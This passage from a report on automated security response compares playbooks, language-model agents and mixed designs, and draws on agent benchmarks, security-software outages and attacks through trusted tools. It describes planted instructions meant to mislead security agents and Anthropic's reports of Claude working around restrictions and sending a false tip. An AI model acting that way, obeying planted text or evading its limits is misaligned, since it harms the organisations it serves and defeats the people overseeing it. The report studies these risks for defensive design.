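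Microsoft has only part of the information needed for the decision. It sees attacks on so many customers that it can estimate *p*, the chance that an attack is real, better than almost any of them. But the customer knows more about *C*, the harm a mistake would do, because it knows which account runs the payroll and which laptop controls a trading desk. A default is therefore easiest to justify for actions like isolating an ordinary workstation, where a mistake does little harm at nearly every company. It is much harder to justify for service accounts. trackr.live recommends that business managers agree on the list of exclusions before the first incident, since the security team can't judge the potential harm alone.

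That list also needs regular review because Defender's authority keeps growing. A company that accepted attack disruption in 2022 didn't agree to predictive shielding, automatic isolation or vulnerability shielding, which came later. Each time a new automatic action is added, the company could have the accountable person decide whether to keep it on. Defender keeps a searchable record of every disruption across the organization, so that person can check what it has done.

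## Language-model agents compared with fixed response playbooks

Defender picks from a short list of actions that Microsoft's engineers built, and the fixed rule that Hutchins prefers always takes the same action. A language-model agent can have much more freedom to decide what to investigate, which tools to use and what to change. This freedom helps when an attack doesn't fit any rule, but it makes the agent's behavior harder to predict. A company can also combine the two approaches by having a model choose among playbooks that engineers have already tested.

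### One theft, three designs

The credential theft on the accounts clerk's workstation shows how the three designs differ. The details of each design here are invented.

The playbook checks whether the alert is high-severity credential theft, whether the inventory lists the machine as a workstation, whether the account belongs to a person, and whether the playbook has isolated fewer than five machines in the past hour. If all four are true, it isolates the workstation, disables the account and pages the on-call analyst. Otherwise it only pages the analyst.

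The free agent gets the alert, a set of tools and a written goal, such as containing the threat with as little disruption as possible. It decides what to look up, when it has enough evidence, what to change and when to stop.

In the mixed design, the model investigates in the same way but can respond only by naming a tested playbook and a target. Separate software checks that request against the company's policy, then permits it, refuses it or holds it for a person to review.

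| Decision | Playbook | Free agent | Mixed design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this an attack? | Alert type and severity | The model's reading of what it looked up | The model's reading of what it looked up |
| What should change? | The same steps every time | Anything its tools allow | The steps of one tested playbook |
| May the change go ahead? | Conditions written in advance | The model's judgment, within its account's permissions | A policy check outside the model |
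| Did it work? | Checked only if the author included a test | The model looks again and may act again | The model looks again and may request another playbook |

### Where each design fails

Suppose the clerk's workstation also runs a script that sends the night's supplier payments, and nobody told the IT department. The inventory lists the machine as an ordinary workstation, so the playbook isolates it and the payments stop. A free agent might notice the scheduled script, disable the clerk's account and block only the connection to the file server. The mixed design could do this only if an engineer had written a playbook for a partial block. The playbook can also do too little. If the stolen credentials belong to the backup program rather than a person, the playbook pages an analyst and leaves the intruder connected.

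An agent can fail in a different way by confidently misreading evidence. Suppose it finds a ticket showing that IT staff are testing password security with the same program. The ticket covers another office, and the test ended on Friday, but the agent misses this and closes the alert as harmless. The playbook would have isolated the machine because it doesn't use tickets. The policy check in the mixed design wouldn't help, because there was no action request for it to refuse.

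To catch this mistake, the policy has to require some actions as well as forbid others. Barbieri and colleagues built a rule checker that can add containment to a plan that lacks it when the logs contain one specific sign of an intruder running commands remotely. None of their 200 incidents contained that sign, so the study doesn't show how well the rule works in practice.

By the earlier estimate, isolating the clerk's workstation is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above about 5%, so an agent would also have to be right more than 95% of the time when it closes such an alert as harmless.

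The free agent may also respond differently to the same alert each time. It might isolate the workstation in nine runs and the file server in the tenth, so a company that tested it once would probably miss the problem. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites earlier research in which agents produced between 2.0 and 4.2 different sequences of actions in every ten runs, and less consistent agents failed more often. Those agents were only searching for answers to questions, and different sequences can lead to the same result, such as when an agent reads the login records before the ticket in one run and after it in another. For containment, changes in the final action matter most. The mixed design doesn't eliminate that variation, but it limits the results to playbooks that engineers have tested, and the policy check can block the isolation of the file server.

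### How often models contain the wrong thing

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) put four models in charge of simulated incidents that began with a phishing email and progressed to stolen credentials, movement between machines and data theft. Each model could search logs, read emails and alerts, isolate computers, block domains and reset users. It had 15 steps per incident, and the attacker kept advancing until the model contained the attack. The attacker had also planted instructions in some of the evidence to mislead the model.

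Each model handled 40 incidents. Barnes's percentages work out to these counts:

| Model | Incidents in which it contained anything | Incidents with a wrong containment | Error rate when it acted | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 | 83% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 37 | 26 | 70% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 30 | 23 | 77% | 8.6 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 72% | 10.6 |

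All four models identified the real threat when they acted, but they usually contained something harmless too. They made 0.42 to 0.44 wrong containments for each correct one, so roughly three in ten containments were wrong. They made about half or more of their containments without first looking up any trusted evidence about the target.

Barnes describes Sonnet 4.5 as partly calibrated because it investigated for longer and made mistakes in the fewest incidents. But it took no containment action in 15 of the 40 incidents. When it took containment action, it made mistakes about as often as DeepSeek, so most of its advantage came from acting less. A company that chose it for its low number of false containments might miss more attacks.

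The scoring also shows why a benchmark's total can mislead a buyer. A correct containment earned one point, a wrong one lost half a point, and failing to contain the attack had no direct penalty. DeepSeek got the highest average score despite making a wrong containment in 26 incidents. The goal in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025) is instead to find the sequence of actions that recovers the system fastest. A plan that recovers a system quickly could still disrupt people, so a buyer needs separate figures for attacks contained, attacks missed and harmless systems disrupted.

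These models are about a year old, and current ones may be much more careful. The experiment also counts mistakenly resetting a password the same as mistakenly isolating a computer.

The 200 real incidents offer a check on the simulation. Barbieri and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each draft two plans per incident, one with the company's approval rules in the prompt and one without. Judging from their published counts, analysts isolated a computer in 191 incidents and didn't in the other nine. The models proposed isolation in 94% of their plans for the 191 incidents and in 35 of their 36 plans for the other nine. Because they recommended isolation almost every time, their recommendations were nearly useless for deciding when to isolate. Nine incidents is a small group, though, and the analysts may have been wrong in some of them.

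The counts also weaken the finding that the rule checker removed 466 unapproved actions without reducing how many of the analysts' tasks the plans covered. Of those actions, 431 restored a computer to service, which the analysts hadn't done in any of these incidents, and the other 35 were the extra isolations. The checker removed only actions the analysts hadn't taken, so it couldn't have reduced the coverage. The experiment shows that simple software can reliably enforce an approval rule, but not that enforcement never blocks something useful.

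Barbieri and colleagues reran the whole set three times, and the rule checker changed about 55% to 56% of the plans each time. This suggests that the overall rate is stable, but individual incidents could still have received different plans in each run.

### What models leave undone

Acting on the right machine may still leave the intruder a way back in. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models copies of the disks from ten hacked cloud servers and each server's alerts and scan results. The models had to explain the intrusion and write a repair plan, which three other models graded against 280 checkpoints.

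Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, averaging 72.4% across finding problems and planning repairs. No model found and fixed everything on any server. On average, the models scored 75.4% on identifying the elements of the intrusion but only 58.8% on finding persistence mechanisms, which let an intruder return after a restart. Every model was better at finding problems than at planning repairs, because they tended to apply the obvious fix and skip the rest.

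This is a reason to be careful about reconnecting the clerk's workstation. An agent could correctly isolate the machine, miss a hidden program that starts every morning, and then declare the machine clean. Isolating a workstation and releasing it therefore need separate permissions, even though releasing it only reverses the isolation. The study can't show how much disruption the repair plans would have caused, because nobody carried them out.

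A strict check on the model's output can leave an attack running too. *PocketAgents* reports 18 trials in which an agent faced a simulated attack modeled on the DarkSide ransomware group. In 13 of them, the agent sent a valid report, and the software blocked the attacker's connection and contained the attack. The attack went unblocked in the other five, four times because the software rejected a report in the wrong format and once because the agent decided not to act. Rejecting malformed reports is sensible, but a company using this design needs a fallback when that happens, such as running the ordinary playbook or paging an analyst. The trials didn't measure how often the agents would block harmless traffic.

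### Instructions and permissions

A company can tell an agent in its prompt never to isolate a server, but this works only if the model follows the prompt. The company can instead give the agent an account that has no permission to isolate servers.

Barbieri and colleagues found that adding written approval rules to the prompt had opposite effects on two models. The share of plans that broke a rule fell from 54% to 47% for GPT-5.2 but rose from 36% to 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Naming the restricted actions may have made Claude more likely to propose them, though the study doesn't test that explanation. The plans were drafts for an analyst to review, so the violations didn't interrupt anyone's work. If an agent had been carrying out the plans, rules added for safety could have led to much more disruption.

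More capable tools make this problem more serious. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, ran commands on a server, or reached restricted data. Two of its four categories of behavior involve Claude working around a restriction. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) gives an example from July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia while making up and performing sample tasks on random webpages.

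Anthropic believes the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. None of them involved an agent defending a network, and a collection of examples can't show how often such behavior occurs. But a security agent could easily meet the same kind of obstacle. If the policy check denies its request to isolate a server during an attack, the agent still has the goal of containing the attack and may look for another way to do so.

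Some of the restrictions Claude got around were already in software, including limits in a tool it was using, so moving a rule from the prompt into the agent's tools is not always enough. The safest place for the limit is the system that carries out the action. If the company's directory refuses every request from the agent's identity to disable a service account, the agent can't get around the limit by switching tools, unless it obtains another identity. A refusal could also end the run and page an analyst, so the agent doesn't keep trying alternatives.

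*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic's response included cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations.

### Designs that limit the model's choices

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* describes one way to build these limits. The model can choose only from six kinds of action, such as blocking an address or disabling a user. The surrounding software checks the format of each target, compares the finished command with a list of permitted programs, limits the number of actions in each cycle, and waits before repeating an action on the same target. In a test with three simulated attacks, the model sometimes named an imprecise target or drifted to a different kind of action, and the checks stopped both kinds of error before any command reached a computer.

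A format check can confirm only that the model supplied a valid address, so it would pass a command that targets the payroll server by mistake. *PocketAgents* also checks whether the target appeared in the evidence the agent retrieved, although its current version does this after the run. That would catch an invented address, but probably not the payroll server's, which appears in the logs every day. The policy check needs a current list of important systems to catch that mistake.

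The checks also take time. In the constrained-action tests, screening the model's inputs and outputs for planted instructions and leaked data raised the median time for a model call from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds on a single desktop-class machine. Because of this delay, the researchers recommend human approval or delayed action. A 14-second delay is too long for inspecting each network connection, but it hardly matters for isolating a workstation, since the average intruder takes 29 minutes to break out.

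*Autonomous AI Cyber Defense You Can Trust in Production*, a sales page from Horizon3, which sells security testing and defense software, promotes a related design. The model explores possible defenses, but every action must follow approved policies and run through deterministic tools, which always give the same output for the same input. Horizon3 claims that repeated runs can reach the same defensive result by different routes, and that it tested the system on data from real penetration tests. The page gives no error rates. Consistency makes a system easier to test, but a consistent system can still repeat the same mistake, such as isolating the payroll server every time.

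### What playbooks cost to maintain

The playbook for the clerk's workstation has four yes-or-no conditions, so an engineer could test all 16 combinations of answers in an afternoon. An auditor could later see which condition led to an isolation. Nobody can list every combination of logs, tickets and emails that an agent might read, so a company has to estimate the agent's error rate from a trial period. That estimate may no longer hold after the vendor changes the model.

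However, the 16 tests show only that the playbook does what its author wrote. They wouldn't reveal the payment script on the clerk's workstation, because none of the conditions mentions it. The author could add a fifth condition, but that would double the number of combinations to 32, and ten conditions would give 1,024. A playbook therefore becomes harder to test as it covers more exceptions.

Engineers also have to keep the rules up to date. InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations*, an account of a large telecom company's network, argues that the main bottleneck in a mature SOC is engineers' ability to update detection rules as threats change. The company's multi-agent system reportedly cut the average times to detect and respond by 40% and reduced human work to a twelfth of its previous level. Those figures measure speed and labor, not whether the agents contained the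 right systems.

*Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026) adds that playbooks need experts to configure them and often contain generic steps that non-experts struggle to carry out. *Operationalizing Cybersecurity Knowledge* (2025) notes that products also use different playbook formats. A company that changes products may therefore have to rewrite and retest its playbooks.

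Agents are most useful where the right answer depends on context that is hard to write into a rule. One CISO told Thurner and colleagues that a company with more than 150,000 employees already uses a language model to triage "impossible traveler" alerts, which are triggered when one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. A rule can calculate the distance and the time, but the logins might have an innocent explanation, such as a VPN, a shared account or a phone that connects through another country. Engineers could write a condition for each explanation they think of, but a model can also take into account ones they didn't.

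### How much authority each should hold

In *Security teams can give AI more room to act* (Gibson, 2026), Sasha Slankamenac of the technology company Dariel recommends giving an agent less authority as its actions become harder to reverse or affect more of the organization. Slankamenac wants business leaders to decide which processes can tolerate an immediate response, accepting that perhaps 1% or 2% of the actions will be mistakes that someone has to reverse. The models in Barnes's experiment were wrong far more often, about 30% of the time. A company needs to know its own agent's current error rate before it relies on such a limit.

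For the clerk's workstation, a playbook at L3 is the better choice for the initial isolation. It acts within seconds on a clear signal, isolating the machine by mistake does little harm, and the cap of five machines limits the damage from a faulty detector. Waiting for an agent to investigate would give the intruder more time and risk the agent wrongly closing the alert.

The agent can investigate while the workstation is isolated. It is reasonable to let the agent read the relevant logs at L4 if the company limits its access to private data. The agent could then recommend releasing the workstation or containing other accounts. The release would need an analyst's approval because models still miss persistence mechanisms.

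For more ambiguous alerts, where no simple condition works well, the mixed design can also run at L3. The company can decide which playbooks to include by asking what would happen if the agent picked the worst one for the situation. If the agent can only revoke a user's sessions, isolate a single workstation or page an analyst, even a bad choice does limited harm. A playbook that disables service accounts could do more harm, so the policy check should hold it at L2 even if the agent rarely chooses it.

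An agent that writes its own commands belongs at L2 under the matrix's rule for unpredictable code. Waiting for someone to read that code makes the agent slow, but it can still help with an attack that no playbook covers. If the same commands keep proving useful, an engineer can turn them into a tested playbook and add it to the menu, so the next response doesn't have to wait for review.

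## Outages caused by security software acting on its own

Limiting an agent to tested playbooks reduces the harm from one bad choice, but the worst outages on record happened when security software made the same mistake on thousands of computers at once. In some, the software worked as designed but responded to a threat that wasn't there. In others, part of the software broke and took down the systems that relied on it. None of these cases involved an attacker, although an attacker could try to provoke a similar outage.

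The difference matters for delegation because an approval gate can stop a wrong response, but it can't stop a security program from crashing the computer it runs on.

### Healthy files treated as malware

At 9 a.m. Eastern time on April 21, 2010, the antivirus company McAfee updated the list of patterns its software uses to recognize malware. With the new list, the software identified svchost.exe, a core Windows file, as a virus. *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* (Bruneau, 2010), published that day, reported that affected computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3 restarted repeatedly and lost their network connections.

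This incident is the closest match to a mistaken automated response by an agent. The software had standing authority to quarantine malware, and it quarantined a file unrelated to any attack. Each quarantine affected one file on one workstation, so it would have looked minor to anyone judging it separately.

McAfee said less than half of one percent of its business customers were affected, according to IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe*, while some outsiders guessed that as many as 300,000 computers went down. The damage was very uneven. Reed (2010), in *Software update shuts down thousands of University of Michigan Health System*, reported that the university's health system and medical school lost nearly a third of their computers. CBS News' *Anti-Virus Program Causes PC Reboot Mayhem* reported that about a third of Rhode Island's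 hospitals stopped treating emergency patients without traumatic injuries.

McAfee had tested the update, but it admitted in a notice, cited in Dark Reading's *Crippling McAfee Virus Update Could Have Long-Term Fallout*, that the tests left out Service Pack 3 with one version of its software. Jason (2010) reports in *Follow-up* that, according to a McAfee engineer, a colleague had changed the test environment to match a government customer's computers and nobody had changed it back.

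Webroot, another antivirus company, made a similar mistake on April 24, 2017. A faulty rule spread for only 13 minutes, but it quarantined legitimate applications. Webroot corrected the classification in its own systems, but this didn't release the files already in quarantine (Webroot, 2017). It issued a repair tool for business customers two days later and still had about 80 support tickets open on April 28. It also warned customers not to uninstall the product, because that would make the quarantined files unrecoverable.

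On January 13, 2023, a Microsoft Defender rule meant to block malicious Office macros deleted shortcuts from users' Start menus and taskbars. Woodgate (2023), in *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions*, explains that the faulty rule did no harm to customers who had it in audit mode, which only records what the rule would have blocked. Customers in block mode got the same false alarms and lost the shortcuts. The corrected update didn't restore them, so Microsoft wrote scripts that could recreate many of them.

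### Security services that broke

On May 29, 2025, an automated process at SentinelOne, which sells EDR software, deleted the company's own network routes. The process was part of an old control system that SentinelOne was replacing, and the creation of a new account triggered it. The system compared the live network settings with its own records, treated the differences as errors, and restored an empty list of routes. Engineers found the missing routes 50 minutes later and took until the evening to restore them by hand, according to SentinelOne (2025).

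During SentinelOne's outage, customers' computers kept working, and the software on them kept blocking malicious activity. But security teams couldn't see what it was blocking or respond manually, according to Axios' *SentinelOne says services restored after hours-long outage* (2025). For a few hours, customers had automatic response without human oversight. If the software had wrongly blocked a program they needed, they would have had no console to unblock it.

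Cloudflare had a broader failure on November 18, 2025. Its bot-management system scores each visit to a customer's website by how likely it is to come from a program. The scoring model uses a file of features that Cloudflare regenerates every few minutes. A change to database permissions filled the file with duplicates, which pushed it past a limit of 200 features. On Cloudflare's newer servers, the software that read the file crashed, and visitors got error pages.

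On the older servers, the same fault left the software running but made it give every visitor a score of zero, so customers who had told Cloudflare to block bots also blocked real people. Cloudflare at first suspected an attack, partly because the network kept recovering and failing again as good and bad versions of the file alternated (Cloudflare, 2025). Most traffic was flowing again about three hours after the first errors.

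A security service can also block legitimate traffic because it responds too slowly. On May 27, 2025, Palo Alto Networks' data loss prevention service, which checks outgoing traffic for sensitive information, failed to return verdicts in time. The company's *DLP Service Degradation* (2025) reports that customers who had chosen to block traffic when a verdict was late may have lost legitimate traffic for up to three and a half hours.

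### CrowdStrike on July 19, 2024

CrowdStrike's EDR software, Falcon, runs a program called a sensor on each computer. CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor to its own computers first, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers could also stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike also updated the sensors with small files of detection rules, called Rapid Response Content, which it sent to all customers at once so that the sensors could recognize new attack techniques quickly.

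In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a sensor that could look for attackers misusing named pipes, which Windows programs use to communicate. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the definition for the detection rules listed 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare them with. For months the mismatch did no harm because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never looked up the missing value.

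CrowdStrike had several layers of checking, but they all missed the same problem. The tests used wildcards for the 21st value, so they couldn't expose the mismatch. The validator, a program that checks each new rule file before release, assumed that the sensor would supply all 21 values.

On July 19, CrowdStrike released two more rules in a file called Channel File 291. One of them required a specific value in the 21st field. When the sensor tried to read that value, it read past the end of its list because the code didn't check the list's length. Falcon's driver runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where an invalid memory access crashes the whole computer instead of closing one program, as it normally would.

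CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that 8.5 million Windows devices had crashed. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many ran critical services. Some belonged to Delta Air Lines, which later sued CrowdStrike.

Withdrawing the file protected only computers that hadn't received it yet. The others had already saved it to disk. Windows loads Falcon's driver early in startup so that the driver can catch malware that also loads then, so an affected computer could crash again before it downloaded the correction. Someone had to start the computer in safe mode, which loads only essential software, and delete the file.

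That work is why repair took days. One executive estimated that each repair took 30 minutes in the McAfee failure. At that rate, ten technicians would need 50 hours, or more than six working days, to repair a company's 1,000 crashed computers. By July 29, about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were back online.

According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the update containing the faulty rules was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, not to block anything. In the Security Autonomy Matrix, gathering data is a read, the class of action that is supposed to change nothing. If a company had required Falcon to ask permission before every response action, its computers would still have crashed that morning.

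### Why a low error rate doesn't limit the worst day

All these failures spread because many computers relied on the same rule, file or service. If one computer got a wrong result, others with the same configuration usually got it too, and an average error rate doesn't show that these errors occur together.

Suppose a company has 10,000 workstations, and an automatic responder wrongly isolates one of them per day on average. If the errors are independent, each workstation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrongly isolated each day, regardless of what happens to the others. If the errors share a single cause, a bad update isolates every workstation on one day in 10,000, and none are wrongly isolated on the other days.

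| | Independent errors | One shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Average wrong isolations per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days without a mistake | 37% | 99.99% |
| Chance of more than ten mistakes in a day | About 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Worst day in ten years | Probably 6 mistakes | 10,000 mistakes (31% chance) or none (69%) |
| Standard deviation per day | 1 | 100 |

Both responders have the same error rate. But at $300 per workstation, the worst day in ten years would probably cost about $1,800 with independent errors, while a day with the shared error would cost at least $3 million.

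Real responders fall between these extremes. If *N* is the number of computers, *p* is each one's daily chance of an error, and *ρ* is the correlation between errors on any two computers, the variance in the daily number of errors is

*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

With 10,000 computers, a correlation of just 0.01 makes the variance about 101 times as large as with independent errors. The standard deviation rises from 1 to about 10.

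The shared-error responder would also look safer in a trial. A 90-day trial would have less than a 1% chance of including the bad day, so the company would almost certainly record no mistakes, while the other responder would make about 90. CrowdStrike also had a reassuring record. The four sets of the same type of rule it released in March and April 2024 all worked, because none used the 21st field.

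The same caution applies to Microsoft's 99% precision figure for automatic containment. The 680 mistakes a month it would allow could be spread across customers at about 23 a day, or could all happen within an hour at one customer. A buyer would need to know the largest number of mistakes in one day as well as the daily average.

A cap on the number of actions limits how large an outage the responder can cause, but the limit depends on whether the cap resets automatically. A responder allowed to isolate five workstations an hour could still cut off 120 in a day after a bad update. Requiring a person to restart it after the first five would limit the outage to those five, but in a real attack on 50 workstations, the other 45 would also have to wait for that person.

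### Staged release and customer control

CrowdStrike's main change after the outage was to release rule files in stages. A new file first goes to a small group of computers, known as a canary group. If they keep working, the file goes to successively larger groups, with a waiting period after each. If CrowdStrike had first sent Channel File 291 to 1% of the affected computers and watched them for an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed, which is still a serious outage but a hundredth the size of the real one.

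Other companies have also adopted gradual releases. SecurityWeek reported in June 2025 that Microsoft requires security vendors in its Windows partner program to release updates gradually and monitor the effects. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) describes a system that releases most internal configuration changes gradually and reverses them automatically if errors rise. Cloudflare finished its program in April 2026, after a second global outage in December 2025 that occurred while its engineers were rushing out protection against a newly discovered software flaw.

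The main argument against releasing rule updates in stages is that customers in the last group stay unprotected for longer. Vendors sent these updates to all customers at once because attackers move quickly. The delay is easier to justify for a rule that might improve detection slightly than for one that blocks an attack already spreading.

Staging also works only if the early group resembles the later ones and the fault appears in time. If McAfee had started with a group that had no Service Pack 3 computers, it would have missed the fault. A crash is obvious within minutes, but a rule that disables the account used to run quarterly reports could pass through every stage before anyone notices.

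Customers can run their own stages as well. One reader told Bruneau that his organization first tried McAfee's updates on an evaluation group of computers, and that this had worked well. McAfee's engineer recommended the same approach to Jason's organization, along with delaying updates so that other customers would find the faults. Jason asked what happens if everybody delays. If every customer waits four hours for somebody else to test an update, they all still install it at the same time. A vendor can avoid this by assigning customers to different stages.

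CrowdStrike now lets customers choose when and where new rule files arrive. A hospital, for example, can update its office computers before those in its emergency department. A small company with nobody to manage the schedule will probably keep the vendor's default.

### Local recovery and leaving the kernel

A method for recovering from an outage has to work without the parts that failed. McAfee's customers could send updates to thousands of computers from a central server, which made the bad update spread faster. They couldn't use that server to reverse the damage because the affected computers had lost their network connections.

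One solution is to keep using the last version of a file that worked. Cloudflare's bot-management software now rejects a file it can't read and continues with the old one. If it has no old file, it lets traffic through without bot scores. Cloudflare prefers this to an outage, but the choice is harder for a control that protects payroll data, because letting everything through could help an intruder.

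Cloudflare also found that its engineers depended on its own security products to reach the tools they needed for repairs. It has since created backup ways into 18 key services, and in April 2026 more than 200 people practiced using them.

The most ambitious remedy is to move security software out of the Windows kernel. Vendors put drivers there because a kernel driver can watch activity across the whole computer, stop a malicious program before it runs, and start before most malware does. But if the part that reads rule files ran as an ordinary program, an error like CrowdStrike's would normally crash only that program and leave Windows running. The computer could then download a corrected file without a technician.

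According to Microsoft's *What's next* (2026), a Windows 11 platform that lets security products rely less on kernel components became generally available on November 17, 2026. Maldonado (2026), in *Microsoft cierra el kernel de Windows a los antivirus*, reports that Microsoft Defender, ESET and CrowdStrike's Falcon have dates for moving to it. Other products may take longer. Geller, a reporter at Cybersecurity Dive, found that only about a dozen of the roughly 100 companies in Microsoft's partner program were working closely with Microsoft on the change.

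Running security software outside the kernel would have prevented most of the CrowdStrike outage, but it would have done much less to prevent McAfee's. An antivirus program outside the kernel can still quarantine the wrong file if it has permission to do so.

### What carries over to agents

Although a language-model agent considers each case separately, its copies can make the same mistakes because they have the same model and instructions, and often the same sources of information. Some mistakes are still independent, since an agent can respond differently to the same alert on different runs. But the models that Barbieri and colleagues tested recommended isolation almost every time, even when the analysts hadn't isolated anything, and a bias that consistent would affect many computers in the same way.

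Staged release therefore also applies to anything that changes how the agent decides, including a new model version, new instructions or a new playbook. A company can try the change on a few dozen workstations and keep the old version ready, but only if the vendor lets it choose when to switch models. If the vendor replaces the model for every customer overnight, the company can't test it first, which is the same problem CrowdStrike's customers had in 2024.

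Staging an agent's updates doesn't help when only the agent's environment changes. Suppose the IT department installs a new remote-support program on 4,000 laptops, and the program looks like an intruder's tool. An agent that has worked well for months without an update could now make the same mistake 4,000 times. A company-wide cap on the agent's actions would limit this. Such a cap is easier to enforce on agents than on McAfee's software, because agents usually send their requests through a central system that can count them, while McAfee's program acted separately on each computer with no central count to stop it.

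An agent can also carry out one large decision in stages. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) shows why this helps, although the software it describes managed network addresses rather than security. An automated task was supposed to delete the internet address ranges that customers no longer wanted, but its request left one setting blank. The server therefore returned every customer's ranges, and the task began deleting them all.

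The task worked through the list gradually, and an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes. By then it had withdrawn about 1,100 ranges, or 25% of the total. It removed about 22 a minute on average, so a rule requiring approval after 50 deletions would have stopped it in less than three minutes. Cloudflare had introduced the task to replace a risky manual process. It had tested deletions that customers requested, but had not tested the task acting on its own. The company now plans an automatic cutoff for changes that happen too fast or too broadly.

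A security agent about to disable forty accounts could first disable three, check that nothing important has failed, and then continue. This would slow its response to a real attack, so the checks have to be short. Starting with a few targets is also impossible when there is only one, such as a payroll server.

Input checks like the one missing from CrowdStrike's sensor would only partly protect against an autonomous agent's mistakes, because a correctly formatted request can still name the wrong computer. Having another model review the request may catch some of these mistakes. But if the reviewer is a copy of the same model working from the same evidence, it may repeat the error, as CrowdStrike's validator repeated the assumption that there were 21 values.

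Moving software out of the kernel does little to change an agent's decisions, because an agent that works through a management console can disable a service account from anywhere. Its permissions matter far more than where it runs. Local recovery also applies to agents, and a company can test it before giving an agent any authority. Technicians could isolate a few spare computers, turn off their own access to the vendor's console, and time how long they take to restore the machines.

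## Security automation as a target for attackers

An intruder who wants to cause an outage like McAfee's or CrowdStrike's could try to use the victim's own security software. If that software can isolate any computer and disable any account, the intruder could use it to isolate every computer and lock out the administrators who would otherwise remove the intruder. Intruders usually have to gather that much access slowly, by stealing one password after another, but a company that installs an automatic responder puts all of that access in one place.

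An intruder can use a security agent's response authority by taking control of the agent, by feeding it false signs of an attack, or by planting instructions where a language model will read them.

### Stolen control, false signs and planted instructions

An intruder who takes control of an automated responder issues commands using a real administrator's login or the responder's own credentials. Computers accept the commands because the credentials are valid, so accurate detection doesn't prevent this kind of attack.

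An intruder can plant false signs of compromise to get accounts or machines disabled without touching the security system's controls. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) found that simulated attack activity led Microsoft Defender to disable all 18 accounts on a test network, including the local domain administrator's, which made the domain inaccessible. The test shows that this can happen, but such a small network is a poor guide to how easily it would happen in a company with thousands of accounts.

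Microsoft told CSO Online that it had no comment on the paper. It advises customers to leave the feature on and exclude selected users, devices or addresses. Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Institute warned that if a company leaves such tools unconfigured, attackers can use them to disrupt administrators' accounts and delay the response. Enriquez calls for governance controls, safeguards that consider an account's privileges, and system-wide limits.

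Planted instructions work only on software that interprets text, so a playbook with four yes-or-no conditions is immune to them. Lee Kwang-wook (2026), in a column on the Binance theft, gives the example of an AI assistant summarizing a supplier's document that contains a hidden instruction to send out the customer list. A security agent is more exposed than most assistants because it reads what intruders write. A planted instruction might cause it to close a real alert or contain a healthy server.

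### Trusted tools that did the damage

In July 2021, the criminal group REvil exploited flaws in Kaseya VSA and sent ransomware through it to hundreds of businesses. VSA is not a security tool, but IT service providers use it to manage their customers' computers remotely.

On March 11, 2026, an attack disabled many computers at the medical technology company Stryker. Stryker (2026) told customers five days later that the attacker had used Microsoft Intune, a device-management product, to wipe the company's internal systems, leaving laptops, mobile devices and virtual servers inoperable. The attack reportedly wiped employees' own phones too, if they were linked to company systems (SRA, 2026). Companies also use Intune for security, for example to erase a lost phone, but it isn't an attack-response product.

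The evidence about Intune is good but incomplete. The main text of Stryker's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed on March 23, doesn't mention Intune and describes a malicious file that ran commands and hid the attacker's activity. The security vendor ThreatLocker later called Intune's role in the wipes unconfirmed. Stryker's direct statement deserves more weight than a vendor's blog, although Stryker made it early in the investigation.

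Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on October 29, 2026. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they had compromised one engineer's computer through a fake coding test. On October 20 they used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transactions. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*) that the new element was the victim's AI, not the attacker's. He thinks none of the other steps needed a model. Binance describes the tool only as internal, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was a security tool.

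None of these cases is a confirmed hijacking of a security agent. They are still relevant because an EDR console gives central control over many machines, the same feature that made Kaseya and Intune useful to attackers. WaterISAC's *CISA Urges Endpoint Management System Hardening Following Stryker Incident* cites that control as the reason endpoint management systems are valuable targets.

### What a cap on actions costs

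The cap on actions limits the damage from an intruder who has stolen control, planted evidence or misled the model, just as it limits the damage from a faulty update. Again, though, it slows the response to a real mass attack.

Suppose an intruder reaches one new workstation a minute, the agent isolates each one immediately, and the on-call analyst answers 20 minutes after the first page. These figures are invented. Once the agent reaches its cap on isolations, it must stop until the analyst approves more. The table compares a real attack with a false one that makes 20 healthy workstations look compromised.

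| Cap | Real attack: workstations still uncontained when the analyst answers | False signs: healthy workstations isolated by then |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 |

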